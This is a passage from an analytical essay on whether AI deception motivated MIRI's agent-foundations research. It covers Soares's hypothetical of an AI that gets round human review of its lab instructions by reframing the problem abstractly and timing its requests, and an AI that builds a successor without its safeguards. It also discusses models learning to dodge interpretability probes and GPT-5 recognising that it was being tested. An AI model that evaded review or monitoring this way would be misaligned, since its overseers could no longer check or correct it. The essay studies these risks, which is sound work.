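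His example is an imaginary AI that designs bacteria with diamond-like shells and sends experiments to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving people. It nevertheless finds a way to avoid human review:

1. Its instructions to the laboratory grow longer, and it notices that long instructions cause delays.
2. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions. The AI can't think about the reviewers, because its training blocks that thought as a step towards deception, so it treats the delays as a technical fault.
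3. It gets stuck whenever it comes close to the real cause. To get unstuck, it translates the problem into an abstract network of points and links, a method it has used for strategy games.
4. It finds a solution there, which is to send about a dozen short requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday.

The training never blocked any methods in the abstract version of the problem, because doing so would have made the AI worse at strategy games and many other tasks. Each step is useful by itself, and none is deceptive. Soares thought the underlying trouble was that avoiding review really would help the AI achieve its goal. A system that is good at discovering useful facts will tend to discover this one too, perhaps by a route its developers did not foresee.

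Soares saw at least two solutions. One was to build an AI with goals that deception would not serve, so that it could consider deceiving its operators and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. Another was to ensure that the AI never combined its thoughts in a way that led to deception. He thought the second solution would require a very good understanding of the AI's mind, and probably a team of people to review each new way of thinking it developed.

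Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, commented on a draft. He said that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than just punish deceptive behaviour. He also asked why the AI would avoid its training in such an exotic way when there might be a more mundane one. Soares thought this was a fair question. He replied that some researchers he had met did think punishment might be enough, and that training an AI to report faithfully would run into a similar problem. But he thought that a method of getting faithful reports even in the worst case would teach people something about deception.

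One footnote connects this to HRAD. An AI that can't solve a problem might write a second AI to solve it, without copying the parts of itself that block deception. Leaving them out isn't a deceptive thought, so the training wouldn't stop it. Soares said this was related to why somebody might study how to get an AI to want its successors to keep its limitations.

That reason to study trust in successors does depend on deception, unlike Fallenstein's argument in 2013, which applied even to honest agents with the same goals. The 2015 paper on corrigibility had already required an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct any agents it built, so the reason isn't entirely new. But that requirement belonged to error tolerance, and Soares mentioned the connection only briefly.

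### From possible deception to theory first

The argument that deception makes foundational theory urgent can be set out like this:

1. A capable system with the wrong goal may behave well so that people will trust it.
2. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it has the right goal.
3. People need to understand how the system chooses its actions.
4. They don't yet have the concepts to describe how a general reasoner does this, so they should develop the theory first.

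The second step is right about systems that can recognise a test. The third is also plausible, although the understanding could be partial. The last step is the weakest, because people can study a system's internals without first having a general theory of reasoning.

*Interpretability* research does this by trying to work out what the calculations inside a network mean. Even an imperfect tool could be useful. Suppose developers have 200 systems, half of them safe and half deceptive, and all of them pass every behavioural test. A probe of their internals flags 80 of the deceptive systems and, by mistake, 5 of the safe ones. Discarding these 85 leaves 95 safe systems and 20 deceptive ones, which raises the chance that a remaining system is safe from 50% to about 83%.

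Yudkowsky had a good objection to using such a tool in training. Training a system until the alarm stops encourages better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In the example, if the developers retrained the 85 systems instead of discarding them, half of the 80 deceptive ones might become safe while the other half only learned to avoid the alarm. There would then be 140 safe systems and 60 deceptive ones. The probe wouldn't distinguish them, and each would have a 70% chance of being safe.

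He also argued that detection would not be enough, because people could know that one AI was planning to kill them and still not know how to build a more powerful AI that wasn't. This is a better reason to work on theory than the weakness of behavioural tests. With a good theory of reasoning, designers might build a system whose goal they could read and choose, as Taylor and Soares had hoped, instead of having to catch a deceptive system afterwards.

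But "AGI Ruin" doesn't recommend a return to decision theory or logic. Yudkowsky thought a fairly simple structure explained why general intelligence works, but he denied that alignment had an equally simple core. He also wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. If he was right, a theory of good reasoning might help people build a capable system without giving them a way to align it.

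Other researchers who started from the same premise chose different remedies. In 2023, Park, Goldstein and colleagues recommended that regulators require thorough risk assessments of systems capable of deception. They also proposed "bot-or-not" laws to help people tell whether they are dealing with an AI, and more funding for research on detecting deception and making systems less deceptive.

Some of the alternatives are theoretical too. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) formally defines deception for agents in structural causal games, which model how players' decisions affect one another and the outcome. The paper draws on philosophical work about deception and includes experiments with language models. Someone convinced that deception calls for more theory could therefore study it directly, without working on logical uncertainty.

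In the main later texts, deception does different amounts of work for each claim:

| Text | Alignment is hard | It must work the first time | Theory is the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Strong support: training may hide a wrong goal | Some support, through many systems failing together | A little: verification needs a definition of optimisation |
| Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", 2022 | One reason among many | It makes preparation harder | No direct argument |
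| Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness", 2023 | Strong support, as an example of a wider problem | Some support: early success may not last | Understanding of the particular AI, and a footnote about successors |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to their book, 2025 | Some support, but the main reason is that training may not produce friendly goals | Some support, but changed conditions matter more | It asks for unusual theoretical insight, but not for HRAD in particular |

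The history of the field also suggests a simpler origin for MIRI's interest in decision theory. The book chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes how researchers working on AI risk in the 2000s adopted tools from decision theory and Bayesian reasoning. AI researchers in general were increasingly modelling systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Anyone who expected advanced AI to fit this model had an obvious reason to study a gap in the theory of rational agents, whether or not those agents would lie.

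### What MIRI later said about its theory programme

MIRI described agent foundations as a focus of its work from 2013 in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, but by the time of that update it had other priorities. It had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while reconsidering its strategy in 2021 and 2022, as it later explained to donors. Scaling back was one reason it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019.

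In April 2024, MIRI told newsletter readers that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development long enough to find a realistic way forward.

That December, MIRI (2024) said that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supported some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

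This is a judgement about how much time is left, not about whether the theory was worth working on. A theoretical programme that needs decades may have been a reasonable bet in 2013 and still finish too late. MIRI may also have doubted its old approach, since Yudkowsky and Soares had come to feel that their own alignment research had failed.

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave a more favourable view, stressing that it was personal. The employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency. They were claiming that the work had clarified people's concepts, as MIRI had hoped in 2018, but not that it offered protection against deceptive AI.

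The timing weakens the suspicion that MIRI began citing AI deception to save its programme. When Yudkowsky's 2022 list and Soares's 2023 essay came out, MIRI had scaled back its alignment research or was still scaling it back, and the 2025 book argued for stopping AI development. MIRI could also have cited deception to justify its past work, but these texts spend very little space defending the choice of HRAD.

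### How far each charge is right

People at MIRI used the argument about deception before 2019, as the 2013 conversation and both editions of the agenda show. Hubinger and colleagues added a detailed account of how ordinary training might produce a deceptive system.

The charge that the argument about deception existed but did not support HRAD is mostly right for the years before 2019. MIRI used that argument mainly against alternatives to its research, such as human supervision and delegation to AI systems.

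Anyone who now says that MIRI chose the HRAD topics because AI might deceive people is therefore adding that reason after the fact. Hubinger, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly did not say this. Soares came closest when he connected deception to research on successors, but he was explaining why somebody might study the problem, not why MIRI had.

The charge that deception became more important to the argument is partly right. The 2018 discussion of subsystems covered it briefly, and a year later Hubinger and colleagues devoted one of the main parts of their paper to it. By then, trained neural networks had become the leading approach to AI, so people had good reason to ask what goals training might hide. But deception did not become steadily more important in MIRI's general case. In 2022 it was one danger among many, and in 2023 Soares warned against treating it as the central one.

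Researchers should change their reasons when the technology changes, so a growing emphasis on deception is a fault only if somebody presents it as the original emphasis. But a better reason to worry about AI in 2019 does not show that MIRI chose the best research topics in 2014.

### What tests on recent models add

The evidence that AI systems deceive people is now much stronger than it was when MIRI wrote its agenda. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported a study of deception and a method for reducing it. *When AIs Scheme*, a blog post by edmon02, explains that developers give a model a text with nine principles, including a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and train it to reason about them before it acts. edmon02 judged the improvement substantial but incomplete.

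Results like these are hard to interpret because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Lessons from Building a Model Organism Testbed* gives an example from Apollo's work with OpenAI's GPT-5, which wrote, "This is a classic AI alignment trap." A model that behaves better in a test after training may have become more honest or better at recognising the test.

This supports the claim that good behaviour can be poor evidence. It also partly contradicts Yudkowsky, who had used deception of this kind as an example of a problem that would arise at the superintelligent level. Weaker forms appeared earlier, in systems that people could still study and retrain, which is encouraging for experimental research. Yudkowsky could reply that if deception came early, more of the other problems are still to come.

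GPT-5's remark also shows that the model had learned about AI alignment. It may have been repeating ideas from human writing rather than working out that honesty would interfere with its goals. So an example like this doesn't confirm the agenda's argument that most goals would give a superintelligent agent a reason to deceive people.

Successful training would not refute Soares either, because he had said in advance that it might be easy to make young AI systems honest and that this would be little evidence about more capable ones. He may be right, but this makes his claim difficult to test before the danger arrives. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a broader version of this complaint when they called Yudkowsky and Soares's book unfalsifiable, in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. A milder review in Lawfare in December 2025 called the book's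 central thesis unproven because nobody had settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system.

Tests on 2025 models can show whether MIRI's early warnings about deception were good forecasts, but not why MIRI chose its research topics a decade earlier. Even if the warnings were correct, that would not make decision theory the remedy for deception.
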